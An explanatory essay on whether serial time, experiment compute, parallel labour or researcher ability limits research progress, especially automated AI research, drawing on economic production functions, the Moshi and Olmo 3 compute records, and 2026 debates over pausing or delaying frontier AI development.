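# What limits research progress: time, computing power or the ability of researchers

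## The inputs to research and how their effects are compared

Research progress is the rate at which a field gains new knowledge or better technology. It depends on how many people do the research, how able they are, what tools and equipment they have, and how long they have. Economists have long tried to measure what each of these inputs contributes and how well one can substitute for another. The answers now matter a great deal to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors. Systems that supply skilled labour cheaply could speed up AI research enormously if such labour is what it lacks, but would help much less if it is short of something else.

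### What a research project uses

Kyutai (2024), a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, reported that a team of eight took six months to build an experimental prototype of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, later examined the laboratory's records and put the full development at nine months. They counted 3,534 training runs on the more novel parts of the system. A training run is one attempt to fit a model to data with a fixed set of design choices. The project used about 3 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI models run). Less than 4% of the computing went into training the models that the laboratory released, while about 71% went into trying out designs and settings, including directions that the team later dropped.

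Much of the work on Moshi had to happen in order. The team first trained a text-only language model as the starting point for the main model. It then trained the main model to represent speech using 7 million hours of audio, then to know when to speak and when to listen, and finally to behave as a helpful assistant using 20,000 hours of artificial speech, which a separate generator had to produce first. If the team had had eighteen months instead of nine, it could have repeated the whole sequence, knowing how it had turned out the first time. It would also have had faster chips and more published results from other researchers.

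Sixteen people instead of eight could have tried more designs at the same time. But they would still have had to teach the model speech before teaching it to be an assistant, and two of them would occasionally have tested the same idea without knowing it.

Better software would have saved effort on discarded runs. The team threw away 1,472 runs, 42% of those in the log, because of bugs, mistaken configurations or badly chosen settings. It cancelled most of them quickly, so they used only about a tenth of the computing, but people still had to write, launch and diagnose them. Twice the computing power would have allowed more runs at once or larger ones. Just 19 runs, each taking more than three years of GPU time, accounted for 30% of the computing.

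More capable researchers might have needed fewer attempts to find a good design. They might also have found one that the actual team would have missed even with eighteen years instead of eighteen months.

### Time, labour and computing power

Calendar time is time as it passes in the outside world. Serial time is the time that research steps take when each needs the result of the one before. A project's calendar time cannot be shorter than its serial time. If the longest chain of dependent steps lasts five months, extra staff cannot finish the project in four unless they find a way to shorten or drop a step. Calendar time also includes much besides the team's own work, such as the wait for a chip factory to open or for a rival to publish.

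Parallel labour is research that many people, or many copies of an AI system, do at the same time. Ability is a quality of each individual researcher, regardless of how many there are. It includes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

Better tools mostly make labour go further, so people usually express their effect as an uplift. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes two kinds. A serial researcher uplift of ten means that the tools help as much as if every researcher did everything ten times faster, while a parallel researcher uplift of ten means that they help as much as having ten times as many researchers. Both raise the amount of work done per week tenfold, but the results differ when steps depend on one another. If a project requires ten decisions, and each needs a week of thought and the outcome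 of the previous decision, researchers who do everything ten times faster can make them all in a week, but ten times as many researchers at ordinary speed may still need ten weeks, less any time they save by dividing up the thinking for each decision.

There are also several kinds of computing power, or compute. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. Training compute is used to train the model that a laboratory finally releases or uses. Inference compute runs trained models, including AI systems that work as researchers. Authors do not always mean the same kind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research in which "compute" means only inference compute, and warns that the model therefore leaves open whether a shortage of experiment or training compute could limit progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),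 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate all three and add data, which in their model is an input to AI capability but not to the search for better algorithms. They found no public figures on how much inference compute AI companies use for research.

Experiments can use far more compute than final training runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the split for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development used 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%, and the final runs used the other 1.49 million. Development consisted of searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes. The total leaves out 4.9 million hours on a different chip, which the institute used to generate artificial training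 data. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and more than 90% in every later stage.

Final training runs took an even smaller share of the compute for Moshi, and López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the system was. The final run accounted for 15.5% of the compute the team spent on Moshi's text-only language model, a well-understood kind of system, but 3.9% of the compute spent on pretraining the main speech model.

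### The production function

To compare inputs, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output of research from the quantities of what goes into it. The one that forecasters of AI most often borrow goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. In words, the rate of progress equals the combined inputs, raised to a power that allows for wasted effort, times a term for how hard further ideas have become. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

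growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, I is the combined inputs, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. In work on AI, A often stands for the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which amounts to a 700-fold rise in A.

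The exponent λ (lambda) represents the parallelization penalty, the loss from duplicated or uncoordinated work when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1 there is no loss, and twice the inputs give twice the progress. A lower λ means a greater loss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes λ to be 3/4, so twice the inputs give 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times the progress, and ten times the inputs give about 5.6 times.

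This penalty applies to parallel labour. If researchers were the only input and each of them did everything ten times faster, the field would do the same work in a tenth of the time, with no more duplication than before. A tenfold serial uplift would therefore give ten times the progress, compared with 5.6 times for a tenfold parallel uplift.

The term A^(−β) stands for ideas getting harder to find. A field gains from discovering each idea only once, and people tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli's examples of these one-time gains in AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β (beta) is above zero, growth slows as technology improves unless the inputs rise. For example, if β = 1 and the inputs stay constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so after a doubling that takes one year,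 the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that sustaining the same rate of growth took more and more researchers everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, as the study assumes, a research staff of early-1970s size working on the chips of the late 2010s would have raised their density at less than an eighteenth of the actual pace.

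To keep the growth rate of A steady, the inputs must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4 and, for technology in general, a β of 2.4, so each doubling requires about nine times the research effort.

The inputs in this formula are hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, but so many lines of research had contributed, from electric generators to LEDs, that they could not tell whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues faced a similar problem with computer chess, where the input might be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. They report that often no measure of inputs fits the data significantly better than assuming that inputs have no effect (λ = 0). Any precise value of λ or β is therefore somewhat doubtful.

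### Combining labour and compute

So far a single quantity, I, has stood for all the inputs. AI research needs at least labour (L) and experiment compute (K), and there are two standard ways to combine them. The simpler is the Cobb-Douglas function:

I = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. With equal weights, both exponents are one half, so ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies output by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, as does ten times as much of both labour and compute. These figures leave out the parallelization penalty, which reduces the gain from ten times the labour to about 2.4 times the output when λ is 3/4.

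Kwa uses a formula of this kind to convert researcher uplift into overall speed-up, which is how much faster research results arrive when every input is counted. The weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, come from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If compute stays the same, a serial researcher uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the overall speed would require an uplift of about 3.5, so a laboratory could truthfully report that its researchers work almost three times as fast even though its research has not doubled in speed.

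Cobb-Douglas has an assumption built into it: however short compute is, enough extra labour can always make up for it. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for other possibilities. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute and labour this way:

I = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1 the inputs are complements, above 1 they are substitutes, and at exactly 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Kwa illustrates complements with left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are of little use without right ones, and substitutes with butter and margarine.

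The table gives the output when labour grows and compute does not, with equal weights and a starting output of 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The choice of σ hardly matters for small changes in inputs, unless σ is close to zero. Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33, 1.41 or 1.46 when σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. With a hundred times the labour, the multiple ranges from about 2 to about 30 over the same values of σ. This is why people can agree on what a few more researchers would do for a laboratory but disagree widely about what a million AI researchers would do.

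Computer engineers have a simpler rule for bottlenecks, Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It applies to a job of which one part can go faster and the rest cannot. If the part that can go faster takes up a share p of the original time, and it becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Say that half of the job can go faster, so that p is one half. Doing that half twice as fast makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast, and doing it ten times as fast makes the whole 1.8 times as fast. Even if it took no time at all, the other half would remain, so the whole can never go more than twice as fast. Had half of Moshi's nine months gone on waiting for training runs to finish, infinitely fast researchers would still have needed four and a half months. (These figures match the table's row for σ = 0.5 because, with equal weights, the CES function at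 that value reduces to the same expression.)

Kwa finds the same cap for a researcher who spends half the week writing code, when each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work to be useful. Infinitely fast coding frees that half of the week for the other work, so output at most doubles. Researchers can move their own hours between tasks but cannot turn spare labour into chips, which is why fixed proportions allow no gain in the table.

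All these formulas treat labour as an amount. They count a more able researcher as a larger amount, say as three ordinary researchers, which implies that enough ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, since the standard formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

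Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks instead. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. Because the tasks are complements, extra efficiency on some can make up for an inability to do the others only up to a point. A capability ceiling is a stricter limit, a level of difficulty that researchers of a given ability cannot pass however long they work.

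Forecasters disagree about which of these limits matters most. Some think it is elapsed time, because research steps have to wait for one another and for events outside the laboratory. Others think it is computing power for experiments, because additional researchers would soon have too little of it to test their ideas. Those who expect the fastest progress think that more and faster research labour can largely replace both time and computing power. Others argue that the ability of researchers limits what they can achieve, even with extra time.

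## The case that time is the scarce input

Some research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, also makes AI more capable and so brings dangerous AI closer. People who do such research have often defended it by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the research can be a bad trade even when this is true. Soares thought alignment needs some work that many people can divide among themselves and some that consists of a chain of insights, each depending on the last. In Soares's view, the researchers were mostly adding to the work that can be divided, while reducing the calendar time left for the chain of insights.

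Soares illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years even if all four are done in parallel. Now suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away. A project that completes all 900 person-years of shareable work but brings that date forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which is too few to finish the four long pieces. Hiring 180 people would have got the same work done without bringing the date forward.

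If dangerous AI were 40 years away, two years would be a small loss compared with a gain of 900 person-years of work. The argument therefore depends on how the longest chain compares with the time remaining, and nobody has measured either. Soares expects a long chain because of the history of science. General relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. In other cases, such as quantum physics and mathematical analysis, a field built on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation had learned enough to see the flaw and was young enough to start again. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

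Soares's main example of shareable work is observing how an AI system behaves, which many people could do at once. Many researchers expect a large number of people to join the work when dangerous AI is close, because the problem will then be urgent, well funded and easier to study. Soares answers that this would add many researcher-years but few calendar years, so it would be enough only if the chain of steps that must be done in order is short.

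The chain might be short, or alignment might not need it at all. Engineers often manage with a craft that works well enough for the systems they have, and alignment researchers might keep improving such a craft from one generation of AI to the next without ever reaching a complete theory. Extra people can also shorten some chains. If finding the next insight is a matter of luck, and one researcher would need ten years on average to find it, ten researchers searching independently would need about one. They would gain much less if each of them first had to spend eight years learning the field. (Soares's example also takes for granted that 25 years would be enough, and some people doubt that any amount of time would be.)

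### The wartime comparison

Wartime projects seem to be a counterexample, since governments have put huge numbers of people to work on technical problems and got results within a few years. Defenders of Soares's argument reply that those people were mostly doing engineering. They say a huge number of talented people can work in parallel once a field's researchers know what kind of solution they are looking for, and that alignment has not reached that point.

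The history of the atomic bomb largely fits this reply. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in late 1938 that uranium splits. Only a few physicists took part in those steps. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb in July 1945. It saved time by doing in parallel what a peacetime project would have tried in turn. For instance, it built plants for several methods of enriching uranium before learning which was best.

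Some steps still had to wait for earlier ones. The project's scientists could not test reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced some, and in 1944 they discovered that it was unsuitable for the simplest bomb design. They reorganised their laboratory around a much harder design and had it working in about a year. That required new physics as well as engineering, so a large and able staff can sometimes quickly complete a step that could not have started earlier, when the basic theory is in place.

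The comparison is weaker evidence about the earlier stage. Wartime governments chose projects that they expected to finish in time to use. Nobody assigned 100,000 people to look for nuclear fission in 1932, so it is unclear whether that many people would have found it sooner.

### What makes research steps serial

Sometimes people cannot state one idea until they have had another. Albert Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall would not feel gravity, saw around 1912 that his theory of gravity would need the geometry of curved spaces, and reached the final equations in late 1915. A colleague who had started on the equations in 1908 would not have known what they were meant to describe. Thinking faster shortens such a chain, and someone who thinks differently may shorten it more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,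 the economist Phil Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Some experiments take a fixed time to run. A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whatever its budget. Part of training an AI model must also happen in sequence, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

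Feedback from the world takes time too. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, writes that investors could in theory pay for a vast increase in computing power at once, but they do not know what it would earn. It expects them to invest a certain amount, release products, see what those earn and then decide on the next step. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects take longer to build.

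Finally, researchers need time to learn. A doctorate takes about five years, and in Soares's account the new generation has to master the old concepts before it can replace them. AI could shorten this step more than any of the others because, as Trammell points out, new copies of an AI system can start with everything existing copies have learned. But copying does not speed up a patient's response in a trial or a customer's decision about whether to buy.

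### A limit on parallel work

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has turned this kind of argument into a model of economic growth. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can repeat everything it did before. Research has no such guarantee, because making the same discovery twice is worth hardly more than making it once. The standard formula for research output allows for this with the parallelization penalty, λ, but sets no limit on how fast research can go. If λ is 3/4, a million times as many researchers make about 31,600 times as much progress, so a year's progress would take 17 minutes.

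Trammell thinks such extrapolations are implausible and gives the example of a factory whose engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first. Trammell does not regard this as a fixed physical limit, because better tools, including better robots, might one day make it possible to redesign and rebuild the factory much faster.

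The proposed change to the standard model is simple. The research input that counts is whichever is smaller:

I = min(R, P)

Here R is the raw input, such as researchers and chips, and P is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people or AI systems divide up a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power at once. While R is smaller than P, extra researchers help as they do in the standard model. Once R reaches P, they add nothing until P rises. This is the same relation as fixed proportions between labour and compute, with P in place of compute.

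No laboratory could have enough chips to avoid the time limit by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each limited to two values, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

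The effect of AI taking over research then depends on how fast P improves. If P keeps up with the research input, progress accelerates as fast as the usual models predict. If P improves more slowly than the input grows but faster than technology in general improves, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

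The table illustrates the three cases with invented numbers. It assumes β = 1 and λ = 1, that automation quadruples the available raw input each time technology doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth in P each time technology doubles | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times or more | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
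| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

In the top row, the doublings become so short that, in theory, infinitely many fit into two years. In the middle row, they fit into about three years and five months, and in the bottom row, no finite period is long enough.

This matters for forecasts because people have tried to work out whether automated AI research would set off an explosion by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. According to Trammell, if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown, we can still conclude that AI research will not explode on a fixed supply of inputs. But if algorithms have improved faster than inputs have grown, we can no longer conclude that it will explode, because P may have kept up with a slowly growing number of human researchers and still fall behind a rapidly growing number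 of AI ones.

Trammell is cautious about how much the limit matters. He thinks a lack of research inputs has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to combine them. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records without years of training, so the switch from human to machine research could raise P in one large jump. Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers, because individual AI systems might develop better research taste, and AI teams, whose members now tend to share the same biases, might become more varied than human ones.

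P is itself a product of research, so this limit is looser than the one in Soares's example, where the long pieces take 25 years whatever happens elsewhere. Time matters in Trammell's model because raising P also involves steps that must be done in sequence. The model does not establish how often P is the scarcer input, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. This would show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

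### When added time helps

If alignment research is short of time, slowing the development of more capable AI should help it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time".

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that "safety progress takes time". He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research and thinks this will help a great deal, because human researchers are too few and too slow. But even if AI systems do nearly all of the work, how much they get done depends on how much time they have.

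Carlsmith also tries to estimate when it would be worthwhile to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If a safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, a year of delay would be worthwhile only if alignment research in that year cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now living. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily manage this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

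In a related 2026 calculation, which Carlsmith summarises, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and found that delays of more than a few years are generally not worth it. This holds even if the risk starts at 99%, because the value of a delay depends on how fast the risk falls while people wait. A year of delay therefore has only drawbacks if alignment research makes no progress in that time.

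Much of the dispute about pausing AI has been about timing. An open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or act in the world to any significant degree, so studying them to understand these dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Amodei thinks current models are very informative and that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

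Some people said in 2023 that a later pause would be better, because alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models. They thought the best time to stop would be just before AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog essay about a debate held that year, calls this position the "surgical pause". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that more capable AI can also do more of the research. The group, which forecasts AI development, therefore criticises rules that hold capabilities research to a fixed share of a company's computing power. Most of the time these rules gain comes early, when AI can do less with it.

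It is hard to know when to start a pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing too early stops people from finding out when the critical period will be, and may give them no extra time during that period, or even less than they would have had. It recommends limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

The case for delaying a pause is strongest for research that needs advanced models, either to study or to use as researchers. It is weaker for the theoretical work that Soares is concerned with. Someone looking for the right concepts for thinking about minds can make as good use of an early year as a late one, unless AI becomes able to do that too. People may therefore disagree about when to pause because they disagree about what sort of research is lacking.

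A pause could also slow the safety research it is meant to make time for. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it made AI more capable. She thought this would slow the work substantially, as drug regulation slows medical research. She also argued that alignment research done before there were interesting AI systems to study had led the field into dead ends.

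The AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, says that the simplest kind of pause would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for safety experiments. Regulators could reserve some for safety research, but the group expects them to find it very hard to tell that apart from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two. It proposes requiring companies to use perhaps a quarter of their computing power for safety work and publish nearly all the results. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would then be funding research that its competitors could use for free. Carlsmith also sees making room for alignment research as the main purpose of slowing down, and notes that simply forbidding everything risky avoids the hardest part of the problem.

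### The effect of delaying one activity

Delaying one part of a project delays the whole only if the rest has to wait for it. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in 2023 thought that AI companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban on such runs might have changed nothing. Chips would also have kept improving during the ban, and companies could have used all the improvements at once when it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for catching up this quickly after a limit on training compute. The first is that the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and the second is that progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

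More recently, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

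In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. That delay is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

This is because Anthropic delayed a training run, not its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The forum writer annawang (2026) calls this build-up of better methods an algorithmic overhang in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It is one of her reasons for proposing that companies delay internal use of new models instead of the training of later ones.

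Amodei also proposed a delay of that kind, under which companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive under such a rule.

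| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
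| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait has a much larger effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs. It slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and the lost days add up over several generations. Still, Gould and Bostock think four months is a small gain from a 60-day rule. Researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

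All these figures come from versions of one model, so they do not confirm one another, and Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain. The six-week delay also may not have changed Anthropic's plans. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post about the announcement, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to move its computing power to later stages of training anyway. If so, even an estimate of two or three days would be too high.

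Some people can still gain the full length of a delay. Anthropic's security staff have six more weeks to prepare before the new model's weights exist, however soon the company catches up. Alignment researchers who need to finish a long chain of work before dangerous AI arrives gain only the two or three days. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would make a great difference to them, while Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day waiting period is 126 days, much less than either.

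## The case that computing power for experiments is the scarce input

By Lifland's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay set the company back very little, because its staff could keep testing ideas in the meantime. Many people in the field think the computing power needed for these tests limits AI research, since laboratories never have enough to try everything. If they are right, losing the chips used for testing would have hurt Anthropic far more than postponing one training run, and thousands of extra researchers, human or artificial, would help it little without more chips.

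### Why AI research needs experiments

A researcher who thinks of a new rule for adjusting a language model's parameters during training can rarely work out on paper whether it will help. The researcher has to train one model with the rule and one without it, then compare them. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that "researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work", and that compute is wasted on a laboratory with nothing worth testing. Ted Moskovitz, who runs Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, makes a similar point in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, saying that people can understand these systems, but only with some humility, because there are always too many variables.

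Nobody publishes a full list of failed ideas, so it is hard to say what proportion fail. Even the successes are mostly small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed widely adopted improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5.

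The improvements also saved less compute together than their separate gains implied. Multiplying those gains predicted that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less compute than an older design, but the actual figure was 7.9. Researchers could have discovered this almost threefold overestimate only by training the combined model.

A failed test does not always show that an idea is bad either. According to Gundlach and colleagues, recent work has found that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training rule, works nearly as well for modern language models as the newer Adam when it is used with the right settings. Researchers had long believed it was inherently worse. To reject an idea with confidence, a researcher may therefore need many runs with different settings.

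### Results that change with scale

Researchers start by testing on small models, but they can't rely on those tests alone to save computing power, because the results can mislead. In 2020 a team at OpenAI studied how to divide additional computing power between a larger model and more training data, and recommended using most of it for a larger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the first study. At the sizes OpenAI had tested, the two approaches work about equally well, and the difference appears only in larger models.

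Other methods can look useless until the model is large enough. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory with only enough computing power to train models of that size might have dropped the idea.

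Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

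At that scale, correcting the balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms so that the contributions add up. For a very small model, the total gain from all known improvements is less than 100-fold. At one small scale it might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

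Part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be a few old discoveries becoming more valuable every year as training compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress, because laboratories would gain less from the methods they already have and might overlook new ones whose benefits appear only at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support the claim about existing methods better than the one about new methods. Existing methods gain from training compute, which is separate from whether a laboratory can run enough experiments. The Transformer, by far the largest improvement they found, was already well ahead of the LSTM in models of a few million parameters, so researchers with very little compute could have noticed its advantage. The figure of 352 is also extrapolated a long way from tiny models. They point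 out that few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might close some of the gap. They did not test improvements in training data, and they stopped at 2023.

Barnett (2025) estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. This fits the view that finding improvements takes more and more compute. But leading companies' spending on compute has grown faster than that, so they may be able to afford more such projects each year. Barnett also doubts that caps on compute alone would slow innovation much.

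### What five researchers expected

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company suddenly had 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, every employee has 30 digital copies, each with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster. The copies run on their own additional chips, and compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate.

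Each researcher estimated how much faster a large project they had worked on would have gone, and how long the company would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table shows their answers as speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years' worth, 3 for 30 years' worth |
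| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 years' worth |

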